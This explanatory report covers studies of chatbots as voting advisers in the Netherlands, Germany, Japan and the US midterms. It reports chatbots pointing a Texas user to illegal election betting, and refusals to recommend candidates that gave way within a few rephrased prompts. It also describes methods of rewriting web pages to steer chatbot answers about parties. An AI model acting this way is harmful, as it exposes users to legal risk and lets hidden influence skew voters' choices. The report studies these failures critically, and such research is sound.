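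The authority wants chatbot makers to block voting advice. Failing that, it wants systems that give such advice to meet the requirements for high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act. Nobody could enforce those requirements at the time of the second test. Security.NL's *Minister* reports that Heerma, the interior minister, told parliament that no Dutch body had the power to act against AI voting aids because the national law needed to apply the Act was not ready. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the minister said that the authority's first report had helped prompt him to talk to companies that offer language models. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

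### Scoring the fit between voter and party

To tell a costly mistake from a cheap one, a tester has to measure distance. Political scientists use congruence, which is how closely a party's positions agree with a voter's own, weighted by how much each issue matters to the voter. The usual formula is:

Congruence = −Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − zᵢ|

For each issue i, x is the voter's position, z is the party's position, and w is the importance the voter gives the issue. The vertical bars denote the size of the gap between x and z, regardless of direction, and the sum runs over all the issues. Perfect agreement scores zero, and worse fits have more negative scores.

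For example, a voter and two parties could each have a score from 1 to 11 on three scales. Depending on the scale, a high score means favoring lower taxes with fewer social services, tighter limits on immigration, or economic growth ahead of climate protection.

| Issue | Voter | Party A | Party B | Gap to A | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 4 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Immigration | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
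| Climate and growth | 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the voter cares most about immigration and gives the issues weights of 2, 5 and 3. Party A scores −(2·1 + 5·3 + 3·3) = −26 and party B scores −(2·4 + 5·0 + 3·1) = −11, so B is the better match. Now suppose the voter holds the same opinions but cares mainly about taxes, with weights of 5, 1 and 1. A scores −(5 + 3 + 3) = −11 and B scores −(20 + 0 + 1) = −21, so A is now the better match. A chatbot with perfect information about every party's positions can still recommend the wrong party if it gives the issues the wrong weights, and people rarely state their priorities as numbers when they chat about politics.

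### Gemini and 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, applied this formula to a survey held after Germany's February 2025 federal election. Of the 7,337 respondents, 6,022 had voted. They had placed themselves on the three scales above and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers uploaded these answers to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, in tables of twenty voters, and told it to fill in the party each voter should choose. They gave Gemini no information about anyone's age, education or actual vote. They took the positions of the seven main parties from the 2024 Chapel Hill survey, in which specialists on each country place its parties on the same kind of scale.

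They compared each recommendation with a lenient benchmark, the party the voter had actually voted for, and a strict one, the party with the highest congruence of all seven. They call the strict benchmark the expert model and treat it as a stand-in for a conventional VAA.

Gemini did well on the lenient benchmark. Following its advice would have moved just over half of the voters to a closer party, left just over a third with the party they had already chosen, and moved just over 12% to a party further away. The average gain was 7.84 points of congruence, equivalent to a party being about one and a half steps closer to the voter on an issue of the highest importance.

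But the lenient benchmark makes any adviser that sticks to the three issues look better than it is. Someone who voted for the centre-left SPD because of its pension policy may be closer to the centre-right CDU/CSU on taxes, immigration and climate. The formula would count a switch to the CDU/CSU as a gain, even though the switch ignores the voter's reason for choosing the SPD. A simple program that always picked the highest-scoring party could never produce a loss on this measure.

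The strict benchmark is more informative. For 32% of voters, Gemini failed to name the closest party, and its mistakes favoured some parties over others. It recommended the AfD, Germany's far-right party, to 29% of the sample, while the expert model recommended it to 19%. Just under 15% said they had voted for it. The AfD won 20.8% in the election, so either the survey reached too few of its voters or some of them didn't disclose their vote. That can't explain the gap between Gemini and the expert model, because both used the same survey answers.

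Gemini recommended small parties on the left too rarely. It chose Die Linke, the furthest left of the seven, for under 2% of voters, compared with 5% in the expert model, and hardly ever chose the BSW, which combines left-wing economic policy with limits on immigration. Most of its mistaken recommendations were still for parties on the voter's own side. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to voters closest to the CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and most of Die Linke's natural voters were matched with the SPD. But Gemini also matched many of the BSW's natural voters with the AfD, and a significant number of the SPD's with the CDU/CSU.

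Atkinson and Saproza suggest several causes but could not test them. The AfD may simply appear more often in Gemini's training data. Gemini may also see the CDU/CSU as softer on immigration than the experts do, which would push voters who want tighter limits towards the AfD. The slant is not a fixed property of language models. In an earlier study that they cite, ChatGPT 3.5 overestimated support for the Greens and Die Linke when it predicted how Germans would vote. (Predicting a vote is a different task from advising on one, so the two results don't contradict each other.)

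Even a small slant could matter in Germany, where a party normally needs 5% of the vote to win seats. In February 2025 the BSW fell short by fewer than 10,000 votes out of almost 50 million. If 3% of those voters, about 1.5 million people, had followed one adviser and it had overlooked the BSW for one in a hundred of them, the party would have lost 15,000 votes.

When the researchers repeated the whole exercise with Gemini, the totals for each party were almost identical, but 15% of the voters got a different party. The Wahl-O-Mat always gives the same result for the same answers. Someone who asks a chatbot only once cannot know whether a second attempt would have changed the advice.

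### Who would gain most

The predicted gain in congruence was 43% higher for voters with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated. The least interested and least educated gained more because the parties they had voted for fitted them less well to begin with, not because Gemini gave them better advice. Its shortfall against the expert model had no significant link to interest or education. Individual gains varied widely, and all the characteristics in the analysis, including the party people had voted for, explained only 9% of the differences.

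This is the best argument for chatbots as voting guides, because conventional guides mostly miss these people. Atkinson and Saproza cite research showing that users of conventional guides tend to be young, highly educated and very interested in politics. Many people already have a chatbot on their phones, and it doesn't make them click through thirty propositions. Older voters also gained more than younger ones, but they may be the hardest to reach. The AlgoSoc survey of Dutch citizens, run by de León, Votta and colleagues, found that 17.2% of those aged 18 to 34 were likely to ask an AI tool for election advice, but only 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

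The study did not test whether Gemini could work out a voter's positions, and how much weight to give each, from ordinary conversation. A survey had already asked the German respondents clear questions and turned their views into numbers. Someone with little interest in politics may tell a chatbot only that rents are too high and politicians don't listen, and Gemini would then have to infer both the positions and the weights by itself.

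### Why the verdicts differ

| | Dutch authority | Atkinson and Saproza |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Election | October 2025, still to come | February 2025, already over |
| Parties | 15 | 7 |
| Voters | 200 typical profiles per party | 6,022 survey respondents |
| Compared with | StemWijzer and Kieskompas | Actual vote; expert model |
| Main result | Two parties first in over 56% of cases | Closest party for 68% of voters |

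The German task was easier, with only seven main parties and three issues, although Gemini had to supply the parties' positions from its own knowledge. The Dutch test covered more than twice as many parties, several of them politically similar, and took place mid-campaign, when parties could still announce new policies. The tests also used different systems, and a good result for one Gemini model is little evidence of how well Grok or Le Chat would do. Without a test of the same model in both countries, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better AI.

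The two studies' findings are more alike than their verdicts. In both countries, the chatbots recommended a large party on the right to some voters who were closer to neighbouring parties, and they almost never recommended some small parties. The Dutch authority would hardly have approved of Gemini's results on the German sample, where it missed the closest party one time in three and recommended the far right about one and a half times as often as the benchmark did. Many of the Dutch mistakes might have been minor under Atkinson and Saproza's scoring, because GroenLinks-PvdA is a reasonable second choice for much of the Dutch left.

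They disagree mainly because they compare chatbots with different alternatives. A chatbot is worse than StemWijzer, but it may be better than voting from habit or a vague impression. A warning against chatbots therefore helps people only if they use something better instead, and the voters with the most to gain are the least likely to open a voting guide.

Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, also concludes that governments should keep the advice available while reducing its risks, among which she includes advertisers who pay for influence. She reports that nearly 5% of British voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections of May 2026. Despite their headline result, Atkinson and Saproza warn that an opaque adviser could nudge voters towards the "right" parties while appearing neutral.

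### Is the closest party the right one?

Both tests assume that a good vote goes to the party whose policies are closest to the voter's, but many voters would disagree. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that people's reasons for choosing a party go well beyond three issues, and sometimes beyond policy. For example, someone who shared the FDP's views on tax might well have doubted its ability to govern, because it had belonged to an unpopular coalition that collapsed before the election. The formula leaves out a party's record, honesty and choice of partners, as well as its chances of winning seats. The FDP won 4.3% of the vote in 2025 and lost all its seats, yet Gemini recommended it more often than people had voted for it.

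Political scientists also disagree about whether even voters who choose on policy alone want the nearest party. In 1989 George Rabinowitz and Stuart Elaine Macdonald proposed that voters look for a party that takes their side with conviction. A voter at 7 on the immigration scale is just past the midpoint of 6, towards tighter limits. The congruence formula picks a party at 5, two steps away, over a party at 11, four steps away. Rabinowitz and Macdonald instead multiply the voter's signed distance from the midpoint by the party's, which gives 1 × (−1) = −1 for the party at 5 and 1 × 5 = 5 for the party at 11. Their rule picks the party at 11, unless the voter finds it unacceptably extreme.

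A voter may also back a party that demands more than they want, because they expect a coalition to deliver only half of those demands. Atkinson and Saproza mention both kinds of reasoning as possible causes of the extra AfD recommendations. If Gemini reasoned in either way, some of its apparent mistakes would be answers to a different but equally legitimate question, though the voter wouldn't know which question it had answered.

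Opinions can also follow party loyalty. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that voters often first decide which politician they like and then adopt that politician's policies. For such voters, a high congruence score is partly a result of their vote, so the score can't be an independent reason for that vote.

Atkinson and Saproza defend their measure as a first test, since an adviser that can't match voters to parties on three clear issues is unlikely to do so on thirty, let alone weigh a party's honesty. This argument justifies rejecting an adviser that fails the test, but not trusting one that passes. The Dutch authority avoids the problem by maintaining that StemWijzer and Kieskompas don't give voting advice and only show which parties fit a user's preferences. In practice the distinction is small, since StemWijzer puts the three best matches at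 the top of the page and research has found that such results influence how people vote.

### A chatbot inside the voting guide

People don't always understand the questions in VAAs, a problem that chatbots might fix. *In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) cites an earlier study in which users thought aloud as they filled in a VAA and had trouble with about one statement in five. Some didn't know what VAT was, for example, and others didn't know the current rate. They tended to guess instead of looking it up. Users also treat "neutral" and "no opinion" as the same answer, but StemWijzer compares a neutral answer with the parties' positions and leaves out skipped statements.

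In the earlier example, suppose the voter with weights of 2, 5 and 3 doesn't understand the immigration question and marks the midpoint, 6, when their real position is 9. Party A now scores −11 and party B −26, the exact reverse of the correct result. If the voter skips the question, the two parties tie at −11.

Kamoen and colleagues added a chatbot to a copy of StemWijzer to see whether it would help. For each of 30 statements, users could click buttons for an explanation of a term, information about the current situation, or arguments for and against. They could also type their own questions. AI software tried to recognise each question, but people had written all the answers in advance, so the chatbot could not generate its own. It had no role in matching users to parties.

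The first experiment tested 93 students in a laboratory before the 2023 Dutch election. Half used the guide with the chatbot and half used it without any added information. The chatbot group called up information for 45% of the statements. They gave a neutral answer or skipped the statement 13.6% of the time, compared with 18.8% in the other group. They rated the guide as more useful and felt much better informed for the election (4.8 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale). But they did no better on seven factual questions about the issues, averaging 3.1 correct answers against 3.0.

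For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 144 people at places such as hairdressers, tattoo shops and municipal buildings. The results were similar, although the fall in neutral and skipped answers was no longer statistically significant. Again, the chatbot increased people's perceived knowledge but had no measurable effect on their actual knowledge. The benefits did not differ by education and interest in politics, but people with less of both asked for explanations of terms more often, while those with more preferred to read the arguments.

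The third experiment, with 159 people before the European elections of 2024, compared the chatbot with ordinary buttons that led to the same information. Users liked the two versions equally, felt equally well informed and gave neutral answers about equally often. Those with ordinary buttons looked up the current situation, the arguments and the parties' positions significantly more often. The benefit in the first two experiments therefore probably came from having information at hand, and the conversation added little. The chatbot also handled typed questions poorly, answering 48% correctly in the first experiment and 27.5% in the third.

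These experiments used small samples and did not measure whether voters ended up with parties that suited them better. They also tested an older kind of chatbot that could only choose among prepared answers, while newer tools write their own. For the 2025 German election, Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched wahl.chat, which answers questions about the parties from their manifestos. Schimpf told Euronews that the tool notifies users when it can't find a party's answer to a question.

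Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages on party positions, drawn from Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer data, and asked where a party stood on an issue. Other AI models scored the answers for accuracy, impartiality and suitable confidence. With a clear passage, the average score for the German parties was 97%. It fell to 86% when the researchers removed the passage, 85% when they made it vague and 80% when they added a conflicting passage from another party. The models also tended to tone down strong political language. Some failures changed when the researchers replaced the parties' names with labels such as "Party A", which suggests that the models were filling gaps in the evidence with existing assumptions about the party.

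## Japan's 2026 election: how the available sources shaped the advice

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so their voting advice may depend on which websites they can reach as well as on what they learned in training. In a study of Japan's lower-house election of 8 February 2026, chatbots overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) to voters with left-wing views, although other parties held the same views. The study argues that this happened because Japanese newspapers try to keep AI companies' software off their sites, while the JCP leaves its website, including its newspaper, open to everyone. There is strong evidence for the pattern but weaker evidence for this explanation.

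Voters had little time to compare eleven parties. The prime minister called the election four days before the campaign began, and the parties released their manifestos only days before the vote. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election* reports that people asked the chatbot Grok about the election in 4,700 posts on X in January.

### One opinion, one party

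Sho Miyazaki, a researcher at Waseda University in Tokyo, ran the study *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (2026) with Andy Hall. They queried five models in the last week of the campaign: OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched only the web and one that also searched posts on X.

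The researchers invented 1,100 voters by combining two genders, eleven regions, town or country, and 25 political conditions. In 24 of the conditions, the voter took one side on one of twelve issues, and in the other the voter gave no opinion. Four models answered for all 1,100 voters on seven days and GPT-4o Mini did so on five, for a total of 36,300 queries. The study calls these 36,300 profiles, but most are repeats. In each prompt, the researchers told the model to search for the latest news and choose one party for the proportional ballot, in which people vote for a party rather than a candidate.

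When the voter gave no opinion, three of the five models chose the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) in 41% to 50% of cases, and no model chose the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) in more than 7.3%. When the voter's only opinion was opposition to any constitutional amendment, the JCP's share rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Support for an amendment raised the LDP's share by 50 to 68 points. Miyazaki and Hall report policy swings of 50 to 98 points, but that range covers only the strongest issues. Demographics made little difference. The largest consistent effect was that the models recommended the LDP to women 0.5 to 7 points less often than to men.

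The prompt described the issue as the voter's most important and mentioned no other opinions, so a good adviser should have given it great weight. Large swings are therefore not a fault in themselves. The problem is that the recommendations went to one party when several fitted equally well. The table compares the models' advice with the parties' own answers to a newspaper questionnaire. SDP is the small Social Democratic Party, Reiwa is a party of the radical left, and Innovation is a party of the right.

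| Opinion in the prompt | Parties that took this side | Change in the JCP's share across the five models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | JCP and six others | +34 to +100 |
| Keep the constitution as it is | JCP, Reiwa, SDP | +37 to +98 |
| Phase out nuclear power | JCP, Reiwa, SDP, Tax Cut Coalition | +28 to +91 |
| Allow couples separate surnames | JCP and five others | +9 to +48 |
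| Build closer ties with China | SDP, Innovation (JCP neutral) | 0 to +60 |
| Accept more foreign workers | JCP, SDP, Centrist Reform | −7 to +6 |
| Cut the consumption tax | JCP and five others | −7 to +6 |

Under the congruence formula used in the German study, parties with the same position on a voter's only issue tie for first place, so recommending the JCP to someone who wants to keep the constitution is not a mistake. But a model that always breaks the tie the same way sends thousands of such voters to one party, which according to Hall holds about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house. Consulting a second chatbot would not have helped, because all five models leaned the same way.

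A party may sometimes deserve to win a tie for reasons the questionnaire leaves out. For example, the questionnaire records which parties want to ban corporate donations, but not which of them already refuse them. The clearest error concerns China. The JCP took no side in the questionnaire, yet a wish for better relations with China raised its share by 60 points in GPT-5 Mini and 42 in Gemini. The last two rows show that the models' tendency to favour the JCP also had limits.

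### From blocked newspapers to a recommendation

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources the models could find. Major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, by listing off-limits pages in a file called robots.txt. A chatbot that follows the file can't fetch their articles, so party websites make up more of what it retrieves. The JCP's website carries *Shimbun Akahata* (Red Flag Newspaper), which has news reports, signed editorials and a masthead, like other newspapers. The chatbot treats its articles as independent journalism, gives them the same weight, and names the JCP as the best match for the voter.

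The study did not measure the first step, the blocking. It relies on Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025), which calls robots.txt an extremely effective aid. But the file is only a request. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which two leading papers, Asahi and Nikkei, allege that an AI company ignored their files and used their articles anyway. In the study's own data, Nikkei was the site that the web-only version of Grok cited most. (A citation doesn't prove that the model had the whole article, since a search engine may supply only a headline and a few lines.)

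Miyazaki and Hall measured which sites the models cited, except for Gemini, which almost never gave links. GPT-5 Mini fits their explanation best. Party websites, mainly the JCP's, were the largest source in 42.2% of its answers, and newspapers in only 12.9%. Grok fits it worst, because newspapers were the largest source in 48% of the web-only version's answers and 41.2% of the other's, yet these two versions produced the biggest shifts to the JCP on the constitution. Citations may also result from the choice of party, since a model that has already selected the JCP could then link to the party's website.

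To test whether the models confused party publications with journalism, the researchers asked them to label 30 web addresses as either news media or public relations. They repeated this 100 times, with and without web search. The models nearly always recognised newspapers and broadcasters as news, but they often gave the JCP's paper, *Akahata*, the same label. Miyazaki and Hall concede that this isn't plainly wrong, because *Akahata* does report news and neither label suits a party newspaper very well. They also didn't test whether a model that labels *Akahata* as news relies on it more when recommending a party.

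The study's follow-ups provide the strongest evidence that the available sources don't fully explain the effect. When the researchers repeated the experiment in March with web search switched off, left-wing opinions still raised the JCP's share in all four of the original models they tested. The effect weakened a lot in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini but not in GPT-4o Mini or Grok. Among newer models, the average rise across the twelve issues was 56 points with search and 60 without for GPT-5.4, 46 and 40 for Grok 4.20, and 43 and 42 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every request without search.

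Live web pages therefore can't be the whole cause, though they seem to matter for some models. APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, attributes the results to the sources models can access, which is more than these tests support. Open websites could still have influenced the models during training, because their text is easier to collect. But the companies don't publish how much of *Akahata* or Nikkei their models were trained on.

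Comparing the two versions of Grok gives a further clue, because they used the same model but differed in what they could search. Adding X changed each party's overall share of recommendations by less than two points, with Reiwa gaining the most. The difference could be much larger on single issues. Among opponents of nuclear power, the JCP's share was about 92% without X and 67% with it. A new source can therefore shift recommendations between parties that agree on an issue, even when it hardly changes the totals.

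The prompts may also have contributed. Every prompt listed the parties in the same order, with the JCP fifth, Reiwa sixth and the SDP ninth, so a model that broke ties by picking the first suitable name would have favoured the JCP over the other two. List order can't explain the result on corporate donations, where two other parties that wanted a ban came before the JCP. Each opinion also had only one wording, and a phrase that the JCP uses often could have led the models to choose that party.

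### Separating the sources from the training

A better experiment would give the model a fixed set of pages and change one page at a time. Much of the material already exists. In *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) followed the links in the Japanese answers and rebuilt the pools of web pages behind them, averaging 63 pages per question. They studied the effect of rewriting a page, but researchers could also use the pools to test the effect of removing or adding pages.

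With web search off, the same model would answer the same voters four times: with the full pool of pages, with the JCP's pages removed, with complete newspaper articles added, and with no pages. Suppose the model recommends the JCP to 90% of voters who defend the constitution when it has the full pool. If that share falls to 40% without the JCP's pages, those pages account for most of the preference. If it stays at 85% with no pages, the preference comes from the model itself. Shuffling the list of parties and rewording the opinions would control for the effects of order and wording.

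To test whether AI advisers mistake *Akahata* for independent journalism, researchers could print an *Akahata* article under an independent paper's masthead, or an independent article under *Akahata*'s. The label would matter if the recommendations changed with the masthead, but better labelling would achieve little if they depended on the text.

None of this would show how a preference got into the model. To investigate that, researchers could train two copies of a small open model, one on an archive that includes *Akahata* and one on an archive without it. Training a full-sized chatbot twice would cost far too much, but a result from a small model might not carry over to a large one.

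### Writing for chatbots

A party that believes web pages shape the advice has a reason to write pages that chatbots will pick up and repeat, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports that American campaigns and influence operations now do this, but it names none of them. In the article, Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a non-profit that works on elections, warns that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may simply reflect who worked hardest to get their content into it. The JCP needn't have planned this, since *Akahata* has existed since 1928 and its free, orderly daily articles happen to suit chatbots.

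Zhang and Xiao provide the best evidence so far that GEO changes answers about elections. They gave three models a fixed pool of pages and asked them questions from the Japanese study and the 2024 American presidential race. They then rewrote one page and compared the new answers with the old. Rewrites that weren't aimed at promoting a particular party rarely helped any party. When the aim was to promote one, the most effective methods were reorganising the page under clearer headings and sharpening the contrast between the party and its rivals. Adding statistics and quotations helped less, and polishing the style hardly helped at all.

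The gains were small. In Japan, reorganising one page raised the proportion of answers that mentioned a small party from 28.6% to 32.7%. The proportion that gave that party the most words rose by about half, from 2.3% to 3.5%. Large parties gained about as many percentage points, so the relative gain is bigger for a small party. In the American test, the Democrats' share of one model's text differed by 11.6 points depending on whether the model was told that the user was a Democrat or a Republican. The better of the two rewriting methods tested with these users added only about two points.

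These figures measure how much an answer talks about a party, and criticism counts as much as praise. Zhang and Xiao did not test whether the models recommended the party more often or whether readers changed their minds. They also guaranteed that the model would receive the rewritten page, which a real campaign can't do. On the live web, the set of cited pages changes quickly. For questions about the Japanese constitution, only 2.7% of the cited pages appeared on every day of the study. A campaign would have to keep publishing to stay cited, as a daily party newspaper already does.

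Even if the effect is small, a party could influence many voters by rewriting one page. If a million people asked a chatbot such questions and the four-point gain held outside the laboratory, about 40,000 more of them would see the small party's name. The page can affect people who never visit it. Opponents can watch a television advertisement and reply to it, but they don't see the private answers that chatbots base on the page. Influence therefore shifts to whoever writes such pages and to the few companies whose software selects them.

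Digital skill doesn't guarantee that AI models will recommend a party, however. *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026) describes a young party that won eleven seats, its first in the lower house. Yet Miyazaki and Hall found that when voters gave no opinion, all five models recommended Team Mirai too rarely to match its actual result. A new party has had less time to appear in training data, and good web pages may not make up for that.

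### Repairs and their costs

In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an essay on the study, Hall proposes that election commissions or non-partisan groups publish every party's positions in a standard format that any AI system can query. The JCP's daily newspaper would then give the party no advantage over the SDP, which publishes less. Voting guides in Europe, and some in Japan, already collect such data. Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026) describes a Japanese website that matched voters to parties before the February election. Publishing the data is therefore not enough unless chatbot makers also ensure that their models use it. Even wahl.chat, the German tool built on party manifestos, uses the AI search service Perplexity to add material from the open web, according to *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025).

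Structured data also depends on the parties' willingness to answer. In the questionnaire that Miyazaki and Hall used, one question was whether to raise social insurance contributions or cut benefits. All ten parties that answered chose "neither", so the data showed no difference between them.

The way a guide converts answers into numbers can also change the result, a problem that *Hidden Distances* (2026) studies with simulated voters. Suppose a voter fully agrees with two proposals. Party A fully agrees with one and is neutral on the other, while party B somewhat agrees with both. Let full agreement count as 1, neutral as 0 and "somewhat agree" as α, which someone has to choose because the parties' answers don't determine it. Party A is then 1 point away from the voter in total, and party B is 2(1 − α) away. The parties tie at α = 0.5, party B is closer at 0.6, and party A is closer at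 0.4.

Better data would not break the ties in the Japanese study either. A simpler solution would be for the chatbot to name all the parties that fit and ask for the voter's opinion on another issue.

A second repair is to license news articles to AI companies, so that newspapers get paid and chatbots can use their reporting. The two sides are still far apart. Jiji Press' *Japan News Media Assn Urges Rules on AI Search Services* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the newspaper publishers asked the government for rules on AI search services, which they accuse of freeriding on their work. Large AI companies can afford licences more easily than small ones, and they would probably sign with national papers first and local ones last, if at all. The choice of papers would also be political, since newspapers have political leanings. The results for Grok also give little reason to expect that more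 newspaper articles would have spread the recommendations more evenly.

Hall also proposes that AI advisers check candidates' claims against voting records and independent research. This is the best defence against GEO, because a campaign can't change its votes in parliament as it can the text on its website. It takes far more work than comparing positions, though, and AI companies have avoided such judgements because they invite accusations of bias. New parties like Team Mirai have hardly any record to check. The checks also need trustworthy sources, and a model that mistakes the JCP's newspaper, *Akahata*, for an independent one could use it to confirm the party's claims.

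## The 2026 US midterms: wrong answers and refusals that gave way

Miyazaki and Hall instructed their chatbots to choose a party, and the chatbots did. American voters who asked chatbots to choose for them before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 usually got a refusal first, but often got candidates' names after another question or two. Many also asked simpler questions, such as when registration closed. Those questions have one right answer, so researchers could check the replies against official rules without first deciding what makes a vote good.

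### Wrong deadlines

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit that studies democracy, sponsored a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews, which put AI answers into its search engine. The consultancy Dewey Square Group asked them real voters' questions about voting rules, likely winners, and candidates' platforms, backgrounds and controversies. According to NPR, 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could make someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all the questions, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim. (Dewey Square also advises candidates on how to appear in chatbots' answers, as Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026)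 reports, so it gains when campaigns worry about them.)

Error rates varied widely between products. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Assuming every product answered the same number of questions, about 13% of these two chatbots' answers had a clear error, compared with under 2% for the other five. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one exchange about Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones. A late date is more harmful than an early one because a voter who relies on it could miss the deadline and be unable to vote, although Michigan also lets people register in person up to election day.

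Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had run part of its test through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send questions directly to the model. Some of Claude's safeguards may not operate there. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes two that are part of the Claude.ai website: instructions on political neutrality in every conversation, and a banner that directs people with questions about voting to TurboVote, a service of the non-profit Democracy Works. Web search may matter more than either. Without it, a model can only repeat the deadlines in its training data, and a program that uses the API gets search only if its developer turns it on.

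IFPG replied that a separate internal study had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar. That meets most of the objection, but a banner above an answer can protect a user even if the answer itself is the same. Anthropic's own tests don't settle the matter either. Two of the models it offered in April searched the web for 92% and 95% of more than 600 midterm questions, but the tests didn't show how often the models then gave the right date.

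Error rates also depend heavily on what the testers count. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI, one of Hall's consulting clients, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI included Grok, which IFPG left out, and IFPG counted only clear errors. Counting answers with any error also penalizes long answers. If an answer makes ten statements and each has a 96% chance of being right, it will contain at least one mistake about a third of the time.

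Chatbots have probably improved since the 2024 presidential election, though nobody can say by how much. In early 2024, election officials and AI researchers at a Columbia University workshop tested five models, also through APIs. They rated more than half of the answers inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections threaten to keep voters* (2024). Gemini answered that there was no voting precinct in a Philadelphia postcode. By 2026 the States United Democracy Center was finding fewer outright errors. It complained mainly that answers were incomplete and often relied on crowdsourced websites.

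### Betting odds in place of polls

When IFPG asked who was winning a race and what the latest polls showed, all seven products commonly cited Polymarket and Kalshi, two sites where people bet on the result. Betting odds reflect a candidate's chance of winning, while polls estimate their share of the vote. A candidate polling at 52% in a two-way race, with a standard error of three points, has about a 75% chance of winning. A voter who mistakes that 75% for a share of the vote will think a close race is already decided and may stay at home.

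Tim Chambers of Dewey Square complains that betting markets are open to manipulation and often wrong. The first complaint is stronger, because a few bets can move the price in a small market. Someone who wants a candidate to look like a winner could buy a rise in the odds, and chatbots would pass it on to voters as news. The complaint about accuracy is weaker. No forecaster on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price, so the odds may well be the best short answer to who will win.

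Chatbots also helped people place bets. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) tested five chatbots with a user who lived in Austin and wanted to put $100 on the Texas Senate race. In 48 of 50 runs, the chatbot pointed the user to somewhere to place the bet. Betting on an election is a crime in Texas, though the companies that run the markets dispute whether state law applies to them. When the researchers asked directly about the Texas ban, every chatbot mentioned it, then added that prediction markets might fall outside it. A user who didn't already suspect a problem could therefore reach the betting site without being warned.

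### From a refusal to a list of names

NPR tested how firmly chatbots refuse to recommend candidates. Its reporters posed as three New York voters: a liberal in Brooklyn who cared most about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulation. They entered identical prompts into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI, covering five offices from governor to state assembly. All five chatbots declined at first. Claude wrote that it wouldn't say whom to vote for, and described candidates from both parties instead. The reporters then said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list, such as one of the most left-leaning candidates, particularly on abortion. Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini produced a list of candidates to match the voter's politics.

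Chambers, who read the transcripts, calls these leaky refusals. The chatbot declines to recommend a candidate, but then in effect recommends one by answering another form of the request. Developers can train a model to decline "Who should I vote for?" because the question is easy to recognise. "Which candidate is furthest to the left?" looks like a request for facts, and a chatbot that wouldn't answer it would be of little use to a journalist or a student. But if the user has just said they want to vote for whoever is furthest to the left, answering the question amounts to recommending a candidate. To prevent this completely, a chatbot would have to withhold ordinary information from people who had revealed their politics.

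Advice that an AI gives after first refusing can be worse than advice it gives openly. Claude gave the liberal voter a quick list with one candidate per race, chosen by the same test for every office. New York's comptroller audits the state's finances and manages its pension fund, so a candidate's position on abortion is a poor guide to how well they would do the job. An adviser that openly accepted the task could have asked the voter what they wanted from a comptroller.

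Real voters got around refusals in the same way. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat who photographed her Los Angeles ballot and asked Claude whom to choose. Claude declined. She then asked it for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, because she wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman. The top two candidates would advance to the general election. If Taylor's aim was to keep Pratt out of that round, her vote would help most if it went to whichever of Bass and Raman he was more likely to beat. If that was Raman, Claude recommended the wrong candidate. Bass and Raman both advanced.

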